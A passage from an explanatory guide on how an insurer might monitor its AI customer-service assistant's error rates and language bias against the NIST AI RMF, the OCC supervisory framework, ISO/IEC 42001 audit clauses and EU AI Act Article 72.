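| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring how the system and its components behave in production |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluating fairness and bias, and documenting the results |
| Measure 2.13 | Evaluating how well the metrics and testing processes work |
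| Measure 3.3 | Letting users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and using this feedback in the metrics |
| Measure 4.3 | Documenting measurable improvements or declines, based on field data and consultation |
| Manage 2.4 | Assigning responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that doesn't work as intended |
| Manage 4.1 | Carrying out a monitoring plan after deployment, including user feedback, incident response and change management |
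| Manage 4.3 | Telling the people affected about incidents and errors, and tracking and recovering from them |

NIST justifies Measure 2.4 by pointing to drift, in which a system's environment changes over time until the system no longer meets the assumptions of its original design.

The insurer can match each line of its monthly record to one of these subcategories.

| Line in the monthly record | Subcategory | Reason |
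|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | Measure 2.4 | Tracks how the assistant behaves in live use |
| Severe errors | Manage 4.3 | Leads to a repair and to letters to 350 customers |
| Faulty answers in Spanish | Measure 2.11 | Holds one group's service to the common limit |
| Questions declined | Measure 2.4 | Tracks another part of the assistant's behaviour |
| Grader verdicts changed on stored answers | Measure 2.13 | Checks the grader, not the assistant |
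| Exceeded limits without a decision after five days | Manage 2.4 | Shows whether the people who can restrict the assistant are making decisions |

Some of these choices are debatable, since severe errors would also fit under Measure 2.4. The exercise is more useful for finding what the record lacks. Manage 4.1 has no line because it covers the whole monitoring plan, but the other three missing subcategories indicate gaps in the record.

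The record has no line for complaints, which Measure 3.3 would require. The insurer could add the share of estimated errors that led to a confirmed complaint, about 1%. It would also need to let customers appeal, for example by asking a person to reconsider a claim filed late because of the assistant's advice.

For Measure 4.3, the record needs a column with the previous month's figures. The staff should also state how large a change they could have detected, because with a small sample they could truthfully report "no measurable decline" while the assistant gets much worse.

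Measure 1.1 calls for a list of what the insurer doesn't measure. The record's heading already lists the conversations excluded from the samples. The staff could add that they don't know error rates by ethnicity because the insurer doesn't hold ethnicity data, and that they test with invented names instead.

### Suggested actions for generative AI

The subcategories apply to every kind of AI. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST lists the risks that each suggested action addresses. Each action's code shows its place in the framework. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, and codes that start with MG belong to Manage. These eight actions relate most directly to false answers and unequal service.

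| Action | What NIST suggests | Lists confabulation | Lists harmful bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-2.5-003 | Check sources and citations before release and during ongoing monitoring | Yes | No |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor continuously whether outputs are equitable across groups | No | Yes |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure performance by group, covering both service and allocation | No | Yes |
| MS-2.13-001 | Model the measurement error of pre-deployment metrics | Yes | Yes |
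| MG-3.2-009 | Retire or retrain models that perform outside defined limits | Yes | No |
| MG-4.1-002 | Maintain procedures for monitoring after deployment, and evaluate them | Yes | No |
| MG-4.1-004 | Use active learning to find failures and unexpected outputs | Yes | No |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record and track reported errors, near misses and negative impacts | Yes | No |

The first action shows another gap in the monthly record, which has no line for citation errors. Reviewers who already treat each citation as a separate claim could supply this figure with little extra work.

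NIST doesn't define "equitable" in MS-1.1-006. The insurer applies the same 5% limit to both languages, and its Spanish answers exceed it at 6.0%. Another organisation might allow any error rate as long as the gap between groups stayed below three points, and the same Spanish answers would then pass. The insurer should write down its definition before it sees the results. NIST also suggests asking affected communities, which could reveal problems the insurer's reviewers miss, such as Spanish that is correct but too formal to follow.

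MS-2.11-002 covers all four bias indicators that the insurer might use: quality of service, allocation of services and resources, tests with counterfactual prompts, and the prevalence of denigrating content. For decisions that rely on the assistant, such as which claims get fast handling, NIST suggests general fairness metrics like demographic parity and equalised odds, but doesn't explain what to do when these conflict.

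NIST suggests measuring denigrating content by having people annotate a fraction of live traffic. It doesn't suggest this for false answers in any of the Measure or Manage actions, although the method works just as well for them. The insurer's reviewers can mark both in the same random sample.

MS-2.13-001, the most demanding of the eight, calls for a measurement error model, which describes how a measured figure differs from the true one. The insurer already has one for its grader, since it knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity. NIST also wants organisations to show construct validity, meaning that a metric measures the concept they care about. Customer ratings, for example, would not be a valid measure of accuracy.

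However, the action covers only pre-deployment metrics. An error model can become outdated after release if an update to the assistant makes the grader less accurate, and Measure 2.13 itself is not limited to pre-deployment metrics, so the insurer has good reason to apply the action to its live metrics too.

MG-4.1-002 is the action most relevant to monitoring. It specifically names confabulation, cyber risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not bias. The word "particularly" before the list means NIST hasn't excluded bias, and MS-1.1-006 explicitly calls for monitoring it. Still, an insurer that based its monitoring procedures on MG-4.1-002 alone could easily leave out the comparison between English and Spanish.

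The four Manage actions in the table do not list harmful bias among their risks, but other Manage actions do. One of these, MG-4.2-001, suggests regular monitoring and published reports on performance, feedback and improvements. An organisation that picks actions by risk label could therefore track its false answers but not publish them, while for bias it could publish reports but not track individual cases.

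For MG-4.3-002, the insurer can log the cases of all 350 customers who were told they had 90 days to report storm damage. Suppose 340 of them still reported it within 60 days and 10 were late. The 10 late reports are negative impacts and the other 340 are near misses. Logging only the 10 would greatly understate the danger of the outdated brochure.

MG-3.2-009 suggests retraining the model. The insurer can't retrain a rented model, but it can stop using it or change the parts it controls. NIST has separate actions for organisations in this position, including policies for continuously monitoring third-party systems and contracts that settle who is responsible for incidents and for changes such as drift. A clause requiring the developer to announce model updates would help the insurer more than most other actions, because developers often don't disclose enough for a customer to notice a change.

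The Profile has no actions under Measure 2.4 or Measure 4.3, the subcategories closest to the insurer's monthly error rate. This is probably because NIST's working group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from). NIST says the actions mainly address these four topics and later versions will cover more. In AI 800-4, NIST (2026) records repeated calls for further guidance on monitoring methods.

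None of the actions specifies a numerical limit. MG-3.2-009 refers to "defined limits" and MG-2.4-004 suggests criteria for switching a system off, but the organisation sets both according to its own risk tolerance. The insurer's limits of 5% for faulty answers and 0.5% for severe errors meet the suggestion, but limits four times as high would also meet it.

### The revision under way

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST says a revised version is in progress but had not released one by August 2026, so the 2023 version remains the one to use. NIST also continues to build on the 2023 version, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

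Nobody outside NIST yet knows what will happen to the bias items. If NIST removes only the listed references, most of the items that matter to the insurer should remain. Measure 2.11 refers to "fairness and bias", and none of the nine subcategories mentions diversity, equity or inclusion. NIST's definition of confabulation also does not use the word "misinformation". A broader revision could remove fairness from the framework's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI.

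Even a narrow revision could indirectly weaken the measurement of bias. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity, so it is an obvious candidate for rewording. If the insurer then relied on a team with no Spanish speakers, that team might never list poor Spanish answers as a risk. Measure 2.11 would then miss them, because it covers only the bias the team identified.

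The insurer should decide whether to compare languages without waiting for the new text. Its Spanish-speaking customers get more wrong answers whatever the framework contains, and discrimination law doesn't depend on it. A company that sells AI to federal agencies must also meet the neutrality principle in M-26-04.

### How bank examiners might use these ideas

On November 4, 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to turn general principles into points that examiners can ask about. The framework is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because US agencies have used that term for AI since autumn 2026, following an executive order. It covers the same technologies as before, including customer service assistants.

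OCC groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this reasoning, the insurer would need stricter controls if it let the assistant register claims, even if the error rate stayed at 3.9%.

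The OCC's supervisory framework includes performance monitoring under oversight. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adjust their metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation to a system's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its performance normally varies and how fast it changes. Monitoring may also cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm".

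The second point is more specific than any of NIST's eight actions, and it would expose a weakness in many monitoring programmes. A random sample of 1,000 answers will probably contain none of the month's severe errors, so an insurer that could show an examiner only its average error rate would have no good answer about rare events.

The OCC writes its components as considerations, but an examiner could easily turn them into questions. The insurer's managers could use the same questions to test their own monitoring, even though the OCC has no authority over the insurer.

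| Component | A question it suggests | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose and permitted use | When must a person take over from the assistant? | Its list of restricted topics |
| Risk classification | Can you undo the damage if a customer acts on a wrong answer? | A separate limit for severe errors |
| Performance monitoring | How do you find rare errors that cost a customer her claim? | Reviews of flagged answers and of questions about deadlines |
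| Human-on-the-loop controls | Who can stop the assistant on a Sunday night? | The named owner, and the time taken in the last drill |
| Model risk management | What do you recheck when the developer updates the model? | Scores on the nightly questions, and a new validation of the grader |
| Reporting and transparency | How many customers got a wrong answer, and how many have you corrected? | The log of the 350 letters |

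"Human-on-the-loop" means somebody actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An owner who is named in the record but can't reach the controls at night would have the authority but not the practical ability.

Like NIST, the OCC sets no error rates. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the OCC and the deposit insurer FDIC want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. Examiners may therefore have less reason to criticise a bank that has a poor monitoring record but no large losses.

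### Whether anyone can fail the framework

The AI RMF is voluntary and sets no thresholds, so it is hard to fail. Suppose a second insurer's assistant gives as many answers as the first's, but 20% of them are faulty, and its managers have set a limit of 25%. That is 40,000 faulty answers a month, compared with 7,800 for the first insurer. If both insurers measure their errors, name owners and document their decisions, both can truthfully say that they follow the AI RMF. A third insurer could decide not to measure bias, write down its reasons, and still claim to have met Measure 1.1.

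Defenders of the framework can reply that a single limit on the error rate would work badly, because the right limit for answers about storm deadlines is too strict for answers about opening hours. A limit would also mean little without a definition of an error, since the rate for the same month depends heavily on what the insurer counts. To make a 4% limit enforceable, NIST would have to prescribe that definition, the sample and the method of checking, and researchers don't yet agree on any of these.

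An auditor can also check whether an organisation has failed by its own standards, but only if those standards are written down. Once the insurer has documented a 5% limit and named the person who must act on it, an auditor can check whether she acted when Spanish answers reached 6.0%.

Voluntary guidance can also gain force when other people use it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that another voluntary NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The same could happen with the AI RMF, though the law firm's prediction doesn't cover it. Air Canada lost its case partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a company in that position would be better off with a year of monthly records than with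 none.

These replies justify using the framework as a checklist, but a company's claim to follow it still isn't good evidence that its assistant is accurate. The second insurer's 25% limit would go unnoticed unless someone outside the company saw it, and NIST suggests publishing results but doesn't require it. A business partner that wants to know how good the assistant is should therefore ask for the limits, the error rates with their intervals, and a list of every change to the limits with the reason for it.

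## What ISO/IEC 42001 performance evaluation asks for

An outside certification body audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and can refuse them a certificate. But the auditors check whether a company has processes for managing its AI and follows them, not whether its assistant's error rate is below some figure. As with the AI RMF, the insurer with 20% faulty answers and a 25% limit could therefore do as well in the audit as the one with 3.9%.

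### What a certificate covers

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a nonconformity as "non-fulfilment of a requirement", and an organisation's own rules count as requirements. Suppose the insurer's written procedure requires two reviewers to mark every sampled answer, but in March only one did. An auditor can record a nonconformity, even though the standard doesn't require two reviewers. An insurer with a vaguer procedure would not have broken its own rules by using one reviewer, so the number of audit findings is a poor guide to how well a company monitors its assistant.

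The organisation also chooses the scope of its management system. An insurer could certify the part of its business that uses AI to detect fraud and leave out its AI assistant, so anyone who relies on a certificate should first read the scope.

Within that scope, the numbered clauses are compulsory, but the 38 controls in Annex A are not. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and writes a statement of applicability, in which it justifies including or leaving out each control.

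### Measurement, audit and review

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Under clause 9.1, the organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. It must also keep evidence of the results and evaluate how well the management system works. Organisations are free to choose exactly what they measure, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

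They have less freedom over methods, which must "ensure valid results". If the insurer reported its 78 confirmed complaints as the month's error count, the figure would be on time and well documented, but too low by a factor of 100. An auditor could object to it without judging what error rate is acceptable. But clause 9.1 doesn't specify sample sizes or margins of error, so the audit depends heavily on whether the auditor understands statistics. The insurer should write down why it chose each method.

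Deciding separately when to analyse results is also useful, because staff can calculate the overall rate monthly but act on a severe error as soon as a reviewer spots it.

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether people follow it. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and report their findings to the relevant managers. At the insurer, someone from the finance department could take 20 of last month's verdicts and check that each has a reviewer, a date and the policy sentence it was based on.

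Under clause 9.3, top management must review the system at planned intervals and decide on improvements. The review must cover trends in the monitoring results, so the insurer's directors need a series of monthly records, not just the latest one. They also need the uncertainty interval around each monthly estimate to tell a trend from chance.

ISO/IEC defines "top management" as the people who direct the organisation or, if the management system covers only part of it, the people who direct that part. If the insurer certified only its customer service department, the head of customer service could be top management. She is also responsible for the limit on faulty answers, so she would be reviewing her own results.

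Clause 10.2 sets out what to do about a nonconformity. The insurer's storm-deadline failure would count as one if its rules forbid the use of outdated documents. Its staff would have to:

1. Correct the fault and deal with the consequences, by restoring the old index and writing to the 350 customers.
2. Find the cause, and find out whether similar faults exist or could occur, for example by searching for other outdated documents.
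3. Take any action needed to remove the cause, such as giving every document an expiry date.
4. Review whether the action worked.
5. Change the management system if necessary, perhaps by requiring a test after every re-indexing.

They must also keep evidence of the fault, the actions and the results. If the insurer required every answer to be correct, each of its 7,800 faulty answers a month would be a nonconformity requiring this evidence. It would do better to set a limit on the overall rate of faulty answers and require a full investigation of each confirmed severe error.

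### Monitoring the assistant itself

Clause 9.1 ends with a duty to evaluate the management system, which is not the same as the assistant. The insurer could have a well-run management system and a poor assistant, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because ISO/IEC uses "performance" for the results of both, so readers must infer which one it means from context. An insurer that read clause 9.1 narrowly might measure only how many staff completed training and how many audits took place on time.

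The more direct provisions on the assistant are two controls in Annex A, with guidance under the same numbers in Annex B.

| Provision | Subject | Can the insurer leave it out? | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 9.1 | The management system and the choice of measurements | No | Share of exceeded limits with a decision within five days |
| Control A.6.2.6 | Operating and monitoring the AI system | Only with a justification | Monthly rate of faulty answers |
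| Control A.6.2.8 | Event logs | Only with a justification | Stored questions, answers and version numbers |

Control A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define and document what the system needs while it is running. This should include at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. An insurer with a live assistant would struggle to justify excluding this control.

The guidance in B.6.2.6 is much more specific than clause 9.1. It mentions error rates, drift and the links between metrics, such as errors and refusals. It recommends basing acceptable values on expert advice and on what people expect from existing non-AI services, which supports comparing the assistant with the insurer's telephone agents. It also allows for deliberately introducing errors, much as the insurer plants wrong deadlines to test its grader.

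In one example in the guidance, an organisation chooses the F1 score as its metric and sets a value that the system should reach. This needs care because the F1 score also depends on how common faults are. The insurer's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, so its F1 score is 0.63 when 3.9% of answers are faulty. If the assistant improved and only 2% were faulty, the score would drop to 0.49, because a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If the insurer had set a minimum of 0.6, the grader would then fail because the assistant had improved. Setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity would avoid this.

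Organisations also don't have to explain in the statement of applicability why they ignored parts of the guidance, so an auditor who finds no error rate can't simply cite B.6.2.6 as a broken rule.

Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs and, at a minimum, to keep them while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. The insurer needs more than this. A log of unusual outputs would not have identified the 350 customers, because "90 days" looks like an ordinary answer. If audits are annual, the insurer should also keep the redacted samples behind its monthly figures for at least a year, where the law allows.

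### NIST's crosswalk and the gap on bias

NIST has published a crosswalk that matches each AI RMF subcategory with parts of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST used the final draft of the standard, but the provisions in the table have the same numbers and titles in the published version.

| AI RMF subcategory | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.4, behaviour in production | 9.1, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 |
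| Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | B.5.4, B.5.5 |
| Measure 2.13, quality of the metrics | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6 |
| Measure 3.3, problem reports and appeals | B.8.2, B.8.3, B.8.4 |
| Manage 4.1, monitoring plan | 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 |
| Manage 4.3, incidents and errors | 9.3.2, B.6.2.6, B.8.5 |

The insurer can use its monthly error rate as evidence for both Measure 2.4 and clause 9.1. Manage 4.1 corresponds to provisions including those on internal audit (9.2.1), outsiders' reports of harm (B.8.3) and customers' expectations (B.10.4).

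The crosswalk can match provisions that have different requirements. Measure 3.3 covers appeals, for instance, whereas the control on external reporting requires only a way to report adverse impacts. The crosswalk also omits some obvious matches. It links clause 10.2, on corrective action, only to Manage 2.3, on previously unknown risks, although corrective action is just as relevant to the incidents and errors in Manage 4.3. An organisation that used the crosswalk as its only checklist could miss this connection.

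The entry for Measure 2.11 is the most relevant to bias. Its only matches, B.5.4 and B.5.5, cover impact assessment, in which an organisation considers how its system could affect people and society. B.5.4 lists fairness as one of eight areas, but nothing there requires counting wrong answers in each language.

An insurer that assessed bias only at launch would probably not conform. Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur", and control A.5.4 covers the whole life cycle. But the insurer chooses the interval, and an unannounced model update wouldn't trigger an assessment under clause 8.4's second condition because no one at the insurer proposed it.

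The insurer could also repeat its impact assessment without measuring anything. Suppose a committee meets every two years, notes that Spanish-speaking customers might get worse answers, and rates the risk as low. If the Spanish error rate rose from 6% to 9% just after a meeting, the assistant would give 900 more faulty answers a month out of 30,000 in Spanish. Customers would have received 21,600 additional faulty answers by the next meeting, and the insurer might still have followed its assessment process correctly.

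The standard can still help with monitoring bias. The crosswalk is NIST's interpretation, and the general monitoring in B.6.2.6 can include separate rates for each language. The insurer can also close the gap itself by adopting an objective such as "no more than 5% faulty answers in either language". Clause 6.2 requires an organisation to monitor its AI objectives and to make them measurable if practicable, so the insurer would have to monitor both rates, and an auditor could check that it did.

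### The monthly record in an audit

An auditor will learn little from the insurer's one-page monthly record alone. She has to choose a figure and trace it back to its source. Suppose she chooses the error rate for Spanish answers, which was 6.0% in a sample of 500. She might ask for:

- the document that set the 5% limit, with its date and the name of the person who approved it
- the list of 500 answers and the method of drawing them
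- each verdict, with the version of the rubric that the reviewer used
- evidence that the reviewers read Spanish and understand the policies
- the calculation
- the owner's decision, its date and what happened afterwards.

ISO/IEC allows this evidence to be in any format, including a spreadsheet or a database export, but clause 9.1 requires documents, so a manager's recollection isn't enough. The auditor doesn't need to mark all 500 answers again, but she should check that the numbers add up. If the file contained only 480 verdicts, with 29 faulty answers, the rate would still be 6.0%. But the missing 20 might be difficult answers that nobody had finished marking. If all of them were faulty, the true rate in the sample would be 9.8%.

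Three problems would clearly be nonconformities.

The grader's calibration is out of date. The developer updated the model on the 12th, and the insurer's procedure requires a new validation after every update, but staff kept using the old figures. Using them also conflicts with clause 9.1, which requires valid results. If the true error rate is now 6% and the grader's specificity has risen from 97% to 98%, the grader would flag 6.7% of answers, and correcting this with the old specificity would give 4.8%. The assistant would then appear to be within its 5% limit while exceeding it.

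In the storm-deadline investigation, staff restored the index and wrote to the customers but never looked for other outdated documents. The auditor then finds an old leaflet about burglary cover in the index. Clause 10.2 requires the insurer to find out whether similar faults exist, so the letters alone aren't enough.

The lead analyst, who runs the grader and calculates the rates, also carried out the internal audit of those rates. This breaks the requirement for impartial auditors in clause 9.2, even if every number is correct.

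Whether the 6.0% Spanish error rate is a nonconformity depends on how the insurer wrote the 5% limit. If the limit is a binding requirement, exceeding it is a nonconformity and staff have to follow clause 10.2. If it is an objective, missing it isn't automatically a nonconformity, because the insurer has to set and monitor objectives but doesn't have to achieve them. In either case, the auditor should check what the owner did about the result.

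### What outsiders can learn from a certificate

A certified company doesn't have to publish its error rates. Under clause 7.4, it decides what to communicate, when and to whom. Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. The guidance also suggests including acceptable error rates in technical documentation, but the company chooses which readers need that documentation. It could publish its certificate and none of its monthly records, so a business partner should ask for the statement of applicability, the AI objectives and the latest internal audit findings.

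Certification could reduce errors because it requires a company to look for their causes and report the results to its directors, and it gives outsiders a chance to notice when nobody has acted. It could also take staff time away from checking answers, or encourage managers to set limits loose enough to meet easily.

Comparing certified companies with others wouldn't show whether certification helps, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. If they already had error rates of 4% and the rest had 8%, the comparison would show a four-point advantage even if certification had changed nothing. A better test would measure the same assistants before and after certification, alongside similar assistants whose owners hadn't applied, using one definition of an error throughout. Until a company provides that kind of evidence, its certificate is a reasonable sign that somebody examines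 the error figures, but little evidence of how good those figures are.

### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but applies only to high-risk systems. It requires providers to have a monitoring plan and to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). Providers use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, whereas a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 mostly checks itself against its own objectives. Like ISO/IEC 42001, Article 72 doesn't set a maximum error rate.

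The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer could be the provider of the assistant even though it only rents the language model the assistant is built around.

Article 72 probably does not apply to most customer service assistants. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The annex also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for home insurance. It would therefore not cover the insurer's assistant while it answers questions about policies, though it would cover a version that ranked job applicants. Banks and other financial institutions with high-risk systems may be able to add the monitoring to plans they already have under financial services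 law.

An EU amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III by sixteen months (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the requirements now apply from August 2, 2028. The European Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the Annex III requirements apply.

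The amendment didn't postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as applicable since August 2, 2026 for some systems in regulated products. But the requirements that providers would check these systems against don't apply until 2028, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect for now. Systems already in use before the new dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such changes, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

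CEN, a European standards organisation, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on March 13, 2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. CEN's approval doesn't make certification compulsory or show that a company complies with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards published for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal create a legal presumption of compliance, and CEN's approval alone doesn't give a standard that status.
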